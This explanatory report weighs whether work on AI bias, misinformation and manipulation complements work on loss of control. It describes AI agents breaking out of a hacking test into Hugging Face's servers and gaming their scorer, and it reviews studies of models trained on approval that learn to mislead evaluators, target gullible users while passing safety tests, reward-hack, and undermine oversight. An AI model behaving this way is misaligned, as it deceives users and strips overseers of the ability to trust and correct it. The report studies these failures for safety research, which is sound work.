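# Whether solutions to AI bias, misinformation and manipulation complement solutions to loss of control

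## What are the two groups of problems, and what would it mean for their solutions to complement each other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people by scoring job applicants unfairly, passing on false claims and talking users into things that are bad for them. Many researchers also fear that people will lose control of AI systems. A separate group of specialists formed around each problem, and people in and around both groups disagree about how the problems are connected. Some hold that work on keeping AI systems under control also reduces the harms people suffer today. Others reply that this work does not reduce today's harms, gives manipulators a better tool, or draws money and attention away from the victims. They disagree partly because "complement" can refer to several claims, some of which may be true and others false.

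### Bias, misinformation and manipulation

Bias means unfair, systematic differences in how a system treats or portrays groups of people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points to automated decisions that affect someone's hiring prospects, credit score or criminal record. For example, a firm might train a model on its own past hiring and then use it to rank new CVs. If the firm's managers seldom hired mothers who had taken a few years off, the model will probably rank such women below equally able men. This can happen without anyone asking for it or noticing it.

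Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Some of those answers may have been harmful only because of what they left out, but a confident false claim about a drug would be misinformation. Other false claims are deliberate. People have already used fake videos to influence elections, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on the assessment of AI that Stanford University convenes every five years. It is hard to say how much of the false material in circulation comes from AI. Bengio and colleagues put AI's share of content flagged as misleading on social media at around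 1%, but that figure can only include material that somebody both flagged and recognised as AI-made.

Manipulation is influencing people through deception, pressure or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. For Bengio and colleagues, it changes someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness or understanding, though they add that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. A borderline case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2026, people talked with an AI designed to agree with them. Infobae reports that the participants became less willing to resolve conflicts and more certain that they were right, and that they preferred these answers. Their preference is a problem because a company that simply gives users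 what they rate highly will drift towards sycophancy.

The three harms overlap only partly. A fabricated video of a candidate is misinformation, and it is also manipulation if someone uses it to frighten voters. But a salesman can manipulate a lonely customer using only true statements, and the CV model above is biased but gives no one false information. A fix for one harm may therefore do nothing for the other two.

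### Loss of control

Loss of control is the less certain worry, but potentially the larger one. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that undermine its human supervisors. In passive loss of control, people and institutions come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control wears away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' judgement among the reasons for handing over those decisions.

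According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control can happen only if a system has the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Infobae reports that nobody had ordered this and that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

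By the strict definition, that was not loss of control, since people did stop it. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, a United Nations scientific panel on AI uses a broader definition, under which control is lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs that panel and also chaired the safety report, said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In February, he and his co-authors had still written that researchers saw the relevant capabilities in rudimentary form, in particular laboratory settings.

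Some definitions set an even lower threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails technically counts as a case. If every chatbot that says something its makers forbade is a small loss of control, then better control reduces present harms by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Under the stricter definition, the link between the two groups of problems is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

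Passive loss of control is harder to identify in a single event because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a small example of how people can come to depend on AI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, had six days to work through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They could not read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team did not believe this agent had deceived them, but had no way to confirm it. As far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong. It would be passive loss of control if courts, banks and ministries depended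 on AI in the same way and nobody was left who could do the checking unaided.

### Alignment, controllability, oversight and preference training

Alignment is making a system try to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. Bengio and colleagues note that the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and that these can conflict. A model that faithfully writes a propagandist's messages, for example, is aligned with the propagandist. Much of the argument about present harms depends on the operator, whoever decides what a deployed system is for, usually its developer or the firm that deploys it.

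Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct and stop a system. It differs from alignment because a system may pursue the wrong goals and still be easy to switch off. Commenting on the July break-in, Cotra told Axios that trying only to secure the test environments was a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations would search for any remaining holes. More secure environments improve controllability for a while, but they don't improve alignment.

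Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, check what a system does and why. For example, a person might read a sample of a chatbot's conversations, or a second AI model might scan an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Oversight can reveal that something needs changing, but the operator then has to want to change it.

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through preference training. The model produces answers to a request, people or another AI model judge which are better, and training makes answers like those more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgements serve as a reward signal, and the model learns to produce answers that receive a high reward.

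The reward is only a proxy for what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training measure without doing what its designers meant to reward. Sycophancy can arise this way, because training rewards agreement if the judges like it. The July agents showed a related problem. Cotra said that even after they had found the answers to their test, they kept trying to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

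### The AI safety and AI ethics communities

Researchers who work mainly on loss of control and catastrophe usually call their field AI safety. Those who work mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms usually call theirs AI ethics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, regards the difference as mostly one of emphasis. He is a mathematician, and he says before making his argument that his own contributions are mostly on the safety side.

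The names for the two groups of problems are disputed. Bristow and colleagues object that if "safety" refers only to human extinction, then discrimination by a police system would seem not to be a matter of safety for the people it affects. They add that "alignment" can be a euphemism, since someone who lost a job to a biased model would hardly call it a misalignment. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. Häggström would drop both terms too, because many leading experts now think that the decisive advances in AI could come this decade, and he finds it odd to call that the long term.

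Bristow and colleagues find that people in AI safety and AI ethics have fewer real differences than the usual caricature suggests, in which one side cares only about killer machines and the other cannot see past today's headlines. The biggest difference concerns probability. People in AI safety generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that humans cannot control at all, while people in AI ethics tend to think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. That disagreement leads to others, including how urgent the matter is and how much regulation would be proportionate.

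Researchers in the two fields also tend to hold different values. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics researchers lean towards egalitarian and prioritarian views, the latter of which give extra weight to those who are worst off. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, and many of its present members joined because they were concerned about human extinction. In many cases, the two fields have barely engaged with each other.

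Still, the two communities overlap a lot. Both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the industry, and both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Many researchers fit neither label. Official documents also differ in whether they treat the two groups of problems together. The risk assessment chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both downstream impacts and loss-of-control risk. Bengio and colleagues included bias in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out in 2026, when they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their stated aim was to complement other bodies that look at fairness and rights.

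### Four meanings of "complement"

Suppose a laboratory that is worried about losing control trains a model not to hide its mistakes from its supervisors, and then finds that the model also misleads customers less often. That would be a spillover, a reduction in one kind of harm caused by work aimed at another. Control work might reduce misinformation even if work on misinformation did nothing for control, or the reverse, so evidence for a spillover in one direction is not evidence for the other. A small spillover would also not justify funding control work for someone who cares mainly about misinformation, because the same money would do more good if spent on misinformation directly.

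Economists mean something more demanding by complementarity. Two measures are complements in their sense when both together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Take a rule about content, say a ban on fabricated quotations from political candidates, and suppose that the rule alone removes 10 units of harm. Better control alone removes 20. If the two were independent, both together would remove 30. Suppose instead that they remove 40. The reason is that a rule works only if the model obeys it, and with poor control the model often fails to. Once control improves, the rule is worth 20 units instead of 10. (All the numbers here and in the rest of this section are inventions, for illustration only.) As a condition:

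reduction from both > reduction from the rule alone + reduction from control alone

Solutions can fail to complement each other even when there are many spillovers. Imagine that the content rule and the better-controlled model catch the same false quotations. The rule still removes 10 units on its own and the model 20, but together they remove only 22, which makes them substitutes. Anyone who has adopted one has less reason to adopt the other. Solutions can also complement each other without spillovers. Better control might remove nothing on its own but double the value of the rule, and a study that looked only for spillovers from control would miss that benefit.

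A third claim, about resources rather than how models behave, is that the two kinds of work do not compete for money, talent and attention. Häggström considers two neighbouring fields, A and B, and their union, C. Here A is AI safety, B is AI ethics, and C is all systematic thinking about the consequences of AI. If the total attention given to C is fixed, B loses whatever A gains. But a surge of interest in A may make people take C as a whole more seriously, which increases the total. Suppose the total is 100 and B has half of it. If publicity for A cuts B's share to 40% but raises the total to 150, B has 60, which is more than before. If the total rises only to 110, B has 44, which is less than before. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and researchers on the two sides disagree about it.

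The remaining claim is that the two communities share a political interest in the same laws and institutions. Bristow and colleagues observe that both see a need for robust regulation and support many of the same policy proposals. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would expose both a lending model that discriminates and an agent that escapes from a test. Such an alliance can work even if the problems have no technical connection, since a coalition can pass a law with separate provisions for each partner. It can also break down over particular proposals. A rule that restricts the most powerful models to a few licensed firms may reassure someone who fears loss of control and alarm someone who thinks those firms already have too much power.

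People often confuse these claims. An experiment in which a safety technique makes a model more truthful is evidence of a spillover, but it is not evidence about whether funders cut their grants for bias research that year. A survey that found no competition for attention would not show whether work on preventing loss of control helps the victims of manipulation.

### Unintended and deliberate harm

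The effect of better control on present harms depends on who wants the harm. Unintended harm is harm that a system does against its operator's wishes, such as a dangerous medical answer from a chatbot whose maker wanted correct ones. Deliberate harm is harm that a system does because its operator or user wants it, such as a fake video that a campaign has ordered. Let c stand for the quality of control, that is, how reliably the people in charge can get the system to do what they want. Then total harm is

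H(c) = U(c) + D(c)

where U is unintended harm and D is deliberate harm. As c rises, U should fall, because the operator now has the means to prevent what the operator never wanted. D may rise, because a tool that follows instructions more reliably is a better tool for bad purposes too. Suppose that an improvement in control halves U and makes deliberate use a quarter more effective. The result then depends on the mixture at the start:

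| Starting mixture | | Unintended harm, U | Deliberate harm, D | Total, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unintended | Before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| | After | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Mostly deliberate | Before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| | After | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The same technical advance reduces harm by a fifth in one world and increases it by a tenth in the other. It removes half of the unintended harm, U, and adds a quarter to the deliberate harm, D, so the total falls whenever U is more than half of D, which means more than a third of all harm is unintended. More generally, if control removes a fraction a of unintended harm and adds a fraction b to deliberate harm, the total falls when aU > bD. So two people can agree about a technique's effect on each kind of harm and still disagree about whether it helps, because they have different guesses about how much of today's harm is deliberate.

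As control improves, intended harm also makes up a larger share of the harm that remains. In the favourable case, where the total has fallen from 100 to 80, repeating the same improvement cuts U from 30 to 15 but raises D from 50 to 62.5, so the total falls only to 77.5. A third round raises it to about 86. In reality the fractions may not stay constant, but because of this shift towards intended harm, early success would be weak evidence that further control will keep helping.

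One complication not captured by the two letters is that operators and users can want different things. An operator with good control can make a model refuse a fraudster's requests, in which case better control reduces deliberate harm. The assumption that D rises therefore fits a harmful operator, or a harmful user whom nobody stops, better than it fits a harmful user of a responsible firm's product.

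Another complication is harm that the operator neither wants nor minds much. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence. The developers may not have intended the dependence, but they did want the engagement. Better control would let them remove this harm but wouldn't give them a reason to. Such harm belongs in U only to the extent that the operator would reduce it if they could.

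Adding up all harm in one unit is also a simplification, and one of the two communities would probably object to it more than the other. For a strict utilitarian, a fall in total harm from 100 to 80 is an improvement, however the harm is distributed. A prioritarian would first ask who bears the remaining harm. If the people who were already worst off now bear more of it than before, she could reasonably say that things have got worse.

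## Why might work on control also reduce manipulation and misinformation?

Preference training rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true or good for those people, so a model can raise its score by misleading them. Researchers who fear loss of control worry about the same weakness, because a more capable system might earn a high score by deceiving its supervisors. The main reason to expect control work to also reduce manipulation and misinformation is that, if the same weakness causes both problems, work on it should help with both.

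### The argument for a spillover

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio places catastrophic outcomes on a spectrum with other harms of AI and gives two reasons for tackling them together. First, unfairness and catastrophe both call for regulation, audits and tests for potential harm, so many of the same measures can address both. Second, he regards bias as part of the wider alignment problem, because biased systems already don't behave as people want. He expects a slight mismatch between what people intend and what a system pursues to do more damage as systems become more powerful, much as rich corporations find more loopholes in the law than poor ones.

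Other proponents claim more broadly that most measures that help with catastrophic risk are neutral or helpful for everyday harms, and vice versa. They allow two exceptions: money and staff are limited, and some quick fixes for today's systems would fail on more capable ones. But a measure that is neutral for misinformation does not reduce it, so someone could accept the whole claim and still deny that there is any spillover.

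In TIME's 2024 interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio compared the two concerns to adapting to climate change and limiting it, and said that we obviously need to do both. He may be right, but building a sea wall does not cut emissions, so if the comparison were exact, work on control would not reduce manipulation and society would have to fund two programmes. Work on one problem can help with the other only if they are technically linked, and the best candidate for that link is the way developers score their models.

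### How a score can reward misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer. R* is whether the answer does what the developers really want, for example whether a program works. Measuring this may take several experts with unlimited time, which is far too expensive for routine training. R_human is the verdict of an ordinary person with a few minutes. Collecting these verdicts is still too slow, so developers usually train a second model to predict them. Its prediction, R_train, is the score that the answering model learns from. R_train has the same weaknesses as people's verdicts, including a tendency to approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

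As a simplification, write the training score as

R_train = R* + e

where e is the amount by which an answer looks better than it is. Training makes answers with a high R_train more likely, whether the points come from R* or from e. Suppose a customer asks whether a watch case is waterproof, and the product description doesn't mention water. "I don't know" is worth 4 points and looks worth 4. A confident "yes" is worth only 1 but looks worth 6, so e is 5 and training favours the "yes". (The numbers are inventions.) The model does not need any wish to deceive. It only needs to produce such an answer now and then, so that training can reinforce it.

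This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The problem is worst on tasks that are hard to check. If the evaluator could look up the watch case in ten seconds, the false "yes" would lose its advantage.

Supervisors of advanced AI are evaluators too. A developer deciding whether an agent is safe enough to work unattended has only an impression of its behaviour (R_human) and has to hope that this matches R*. Bengio argues that reinforcement learning makes a model try to please and convince the annotators who judge it, and that this may lead to deception and to false explanations of its own behaviour. On this account, a model lies to customers and supervisors for the same reason, which is that its score differs from the aim the score was meant to measure. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to manipulate their scoring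 system fit this account.

### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on the user's own thumbs up or down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. They then trained it to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings, in four kinds of situation.

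In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of a chatbot that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking conversations, the booking software returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when users were unsure whether to try something risky, and to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. The original model had behaved well in nearly every situation, but it learned these behaviors in only a few rounds of training.

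Most people don't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with mostly independent-minded users and a few gullible ones. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

This result also matters for control, because a system that misbehaves only with people who will not object can pass most inspections. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their models, the model trained with 2% gullible users did no worse than the original. A dangerous system that behaves well whenever a competent supervisor is watching would present the same problem on a larger scale.

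The experiment shows that approval training can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but not how often commercial training does so. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of the four situations, in which users were unsure about a risky step, unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, though the pattern recurred in Gemma 2 models up to about three times as large.

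### Models trained on evaluators' approval

Most preference training relies on the approval of paid annotators or of models that imitate human judges, not of the people the model will later advise. Wen and colleagues tested with human evaluators whether such training could still teach a model to mislead. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. After both models had undergone RLHF, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

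After the training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The reading model supported false answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tried, even though it was wrong. Wen and colleagues warn that future systems trained this way might cause people to lose control without knowing it.

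These numbers should be discounted heavily. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code. (Carroll also co-led the experiments with gullible users, so he is not hostile to the general idea.) The software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The scoring model was never given the story at all, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. Training could therefore reward little besides persuasiveness.

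Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups by giving both models the story, switching to a newer base model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the old faults and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two set-ups. It is still unclear whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but their work leaves little reason to treat the original percentages as typical.

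The repaired set-up also adds to the argument for spillover, because the model could reach the honest answer and earned more points for it than for a bluff. Many oversight researchers are trying to give judges better information, and doing so here, along with giving the model better information, seems to have made its answers more truthful.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on users' feedback in particular has already led production systems to do so. The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product dates from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version was too eager to please. The case fits the argument in two ways, because OpenAI's measures of success had failed to catch an unwanted behaviour that harmed users, and its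 control over the product let it limit that harm by going back to an older version.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Businesses also have their own scores, such as sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and training reinforced the version that the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

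El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare new messages with the product descriptions, biographies and articles they were based on. The discrepancies could be small. One description of a watch case did not mention silicone, but after training the model advertised the case as soft, flexible silicone. An article on a bombing reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave 80. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with the variant that used the audience's thoughts.

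| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

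The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, as the argument predicts. But the effects are smaller than the abstract suggests. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so greater popularity did not always come with more disinformation. Qwen misrepresented more products although its sales hardly improved. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

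El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show whether falsehoods were the reason.

The most useful finding here may be that the falsehoods increased even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. Training rewarded the models for something other than truthfulness. A supervisor who relies on instructions to keep a powerful agent within bounds would have reason to worry about that, even if they didn't care about these particular falsehoods.

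### Emergent misalignment

Research on what happens inside models offers another reason to expect spillovers. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training on a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (recounted in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

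Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect did not require bad code. They wrote wrong advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

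The researchers obtained similar results with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave the model a higher score when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad answers to imitate. Faulty scoring in one field, such as accidentally rewarding false medical advice, can therefore be enough to make a model behave badly in others.

Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, though it did not become broadly malicious. This was one of their smaller results, but it bears most directly on the link between the two groups of problems, because reward hacking, a common fault of ordinary training, raised the risks of deception and loss of control at the same time.

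*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar connection after repeating the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, but by only 13.4 points on a general alignment test. The same training seldom had this effect in four other model families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. However, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which training on bad medical, financial and sporting advice caused misalignment in three families, so the choice of training examples matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of misalignment as broad "yet uneven" across questions, even within an affected model.

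Wang and colleagues studied why a model trained to give bad car advice might also suggest robbing a bank. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to act like a character who gives bad advice on every subject.

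In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four models with public weights. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation, among others, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could induce misalignment in up to 62% of an aligned model's answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

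Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on only 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared. This single repair removed a whole range of bad behaviour, which is close to what proponents of spillover hope for. But the researchers had caused the misalignment themselves, with thousands of bad examples, so they knew it was there. When they fine-tuned on natural text by human writers, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A chatbot that has learned over months that flattery is rewarded may have a different fault, which 200 examples might not repair.

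There is less evidence that training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it biased than that it makes it deceptive. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes the questions in the original study as covering "social views" as well as power and harm, so bigoted opinions could count as misalignment. But none of Wang and colleagues' eight categories of question compares how a model treats different groups. A model that no longer praises tyrants could still rank mothers' CVs too low.

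### Does a shared cause mean a shared remedy?

Work on control can also reduce manipulation if it addresses a cause that both problems share, but not if it only addresses a later step specific to loss of control. Similarly, quitting smoking lowers the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, while removing a lung tumor doesn't treat heart disease.

Work on the score itself has the best chance of helping with both. Wen and colleagues also trained models on R*, a hard-to-obtain measure of whether an answer is really correct. Those models were more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. A supervisor who can recognise a bad answer is useful whether the answer concerns a watch case or the safety of a power station. But R* was available only because the researchers had chosen tasks with known answers, and a question such as "should I leave my husband?" has no known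 answer.

Developers can also control an agent by confining it to a closed test environment, restricting its internet access or making it easier to switch off. These measures may prevent a catastrophe, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot from encouraging an addict, which takes only a conversation. It is less clear whether detectors would help. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it (99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance), but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

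Williams and colleagues tested remedies on models that had learned to manipulate users. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, the models manipulated people almost as much as before but scored better on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was under control. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, though, this filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of travelling instead, which also raised its score without serving the intended aim and was harder to see.

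Developers don't appear to rely on one remedy for every harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists typical remedies for different harms. Developers address misinformation by tying answers to sources and training models to express appropriate uncertainty. They address manipulation by training a model's character, requiring transparency or making the product take more effort to use. They address autonomous misalignment by testing for dangerous capabilities, overseeing models and studying their inner workings. Bias and autonomous misalignment share one remedy, training a model on written principles. Laukkonen and colleagues criticize this harm-by-harm approach as a game of whack-a-mole. The list describes only current practice, so it doesn't rule out a common remedy.

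The argument for spillover also assumes that the operator wants the gap closed. A travel company whose assistant invents bookings has a strong reason to fix the problem, because its customers will soon complain. The shop selling the watch case may not have such a reason. If its owner wants honest advertising, the invented claim about silicone is an alignment failure that better training could repair. If the owner cares only about sales, the model has done what the owner rewarded, and aligning it more closely with the owner would not remove the false claim. El and Zou note that the harm from such deception usually falls on the public, while the firm may have to answer for it only if a court finds it liable. They call for stronger governance and better incentives, as well as wider testing during training.

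Bengio can reply that he counts such firms as part of the alignment problem, since he also worries about corporations whose goals conflict with society's needs. Under this broader definition, the shop is misaligned even if its model is aligned. But correcting the shop's behavior would then require consumer law or a change in the owner's incentives, and making the model more controllable would provide neither.

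The case of the gullible 2% falls between those of the travel company and the shop. Most operators would be horrified to learn that their chatbot was urging a few addicts to relapse. But the average satisfaction score is still excellent, because those users give the chatbot a thumbs up and the other 98% are content. Control work would help these users only if someone used it to look for them.

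## Does training on human preferences make models less biased and more truthful?

Preference training is the best-documented test of whether work on control also reduces present harms. Researchers first used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and almost every chatbot has now gone through some form of it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's Alignment team applied it to GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to produce the InstructGPT models. The team also saw the method as a building block for aligning superhuman systems later on. But they counted being truthful and unbiased among the things that users implicitly want, so some of what looks like a spillover may have been intended.

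### What the training changes

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it picks up stereotypes along with grammar. Ouyang and colleagues then hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors also ranked the model's own answers, and the researchers trained the model further by reinforcement learning, using a score based on those rankings.

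The reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the imitation step. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, give the standard formula for the training objective. If training reached the exact optimum of its main part (the score minus the penalty), the odds of answer A against answer B to the same question would be

odds after = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

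where r is the score of each answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks whether women are bad at maths, and the model initially agrees half the time. If the judges prefer disagreement by 4 points and β is 1, agreement falls to less than 2%. Now suppose a manager asks which of two equally good applicants, Anna or Tom, would suit a job as a receptionist, and the model picks Anna 80% of the time. The judges see nothing wrong with either answer, so r_A equals r_B and the model still picks Anna 80% of the time after training. (The numbers are inventions.)

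Preference training is likely to suppress biased statements but leave biased associations, because judges score answers one at a time. A judge can see that a single statement is offensive, but a tendency to steer women towards reception work shows up only when someone compares hundreds of answers. However, the same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so training on one question also affects others, and a hidden association could shrink or grow as a side effect.

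### Two early experiments

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Li and colleagues used four smaller models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and trained them on about 100,000 examples from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic had released. They measured each model before training, after the imitation step and after preference learning, for which they tried two algorithms.

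| Property | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 | Li and colleagues: after training compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Invented information in 21% of answers that should have relied on the user's text, down from 41% | Accuracy down by 25% |
| Toxicity | About 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, no advantage otherwise | No clear change |
| Bias | No significant improvement | Agreement with stereotypes up by 150% |

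The percentages in the last column are relative changes, averaged over the models and both algorithms. Li and colleagues also found that their models revealed private information 12% more often after training, even though the user had asked them to keep it confidential. They attribute the increase to people rewarding helpfulness, since a helpful model tends to provide what someone asks for.

### Truthfulness

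The two experiments got opposite results on truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods. But in their detailed results they call the gain "small but significant", and one version of their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Li and colleagues' models got worse on a multiple-choice form of the same test, and most of the decline came from the imitation step.

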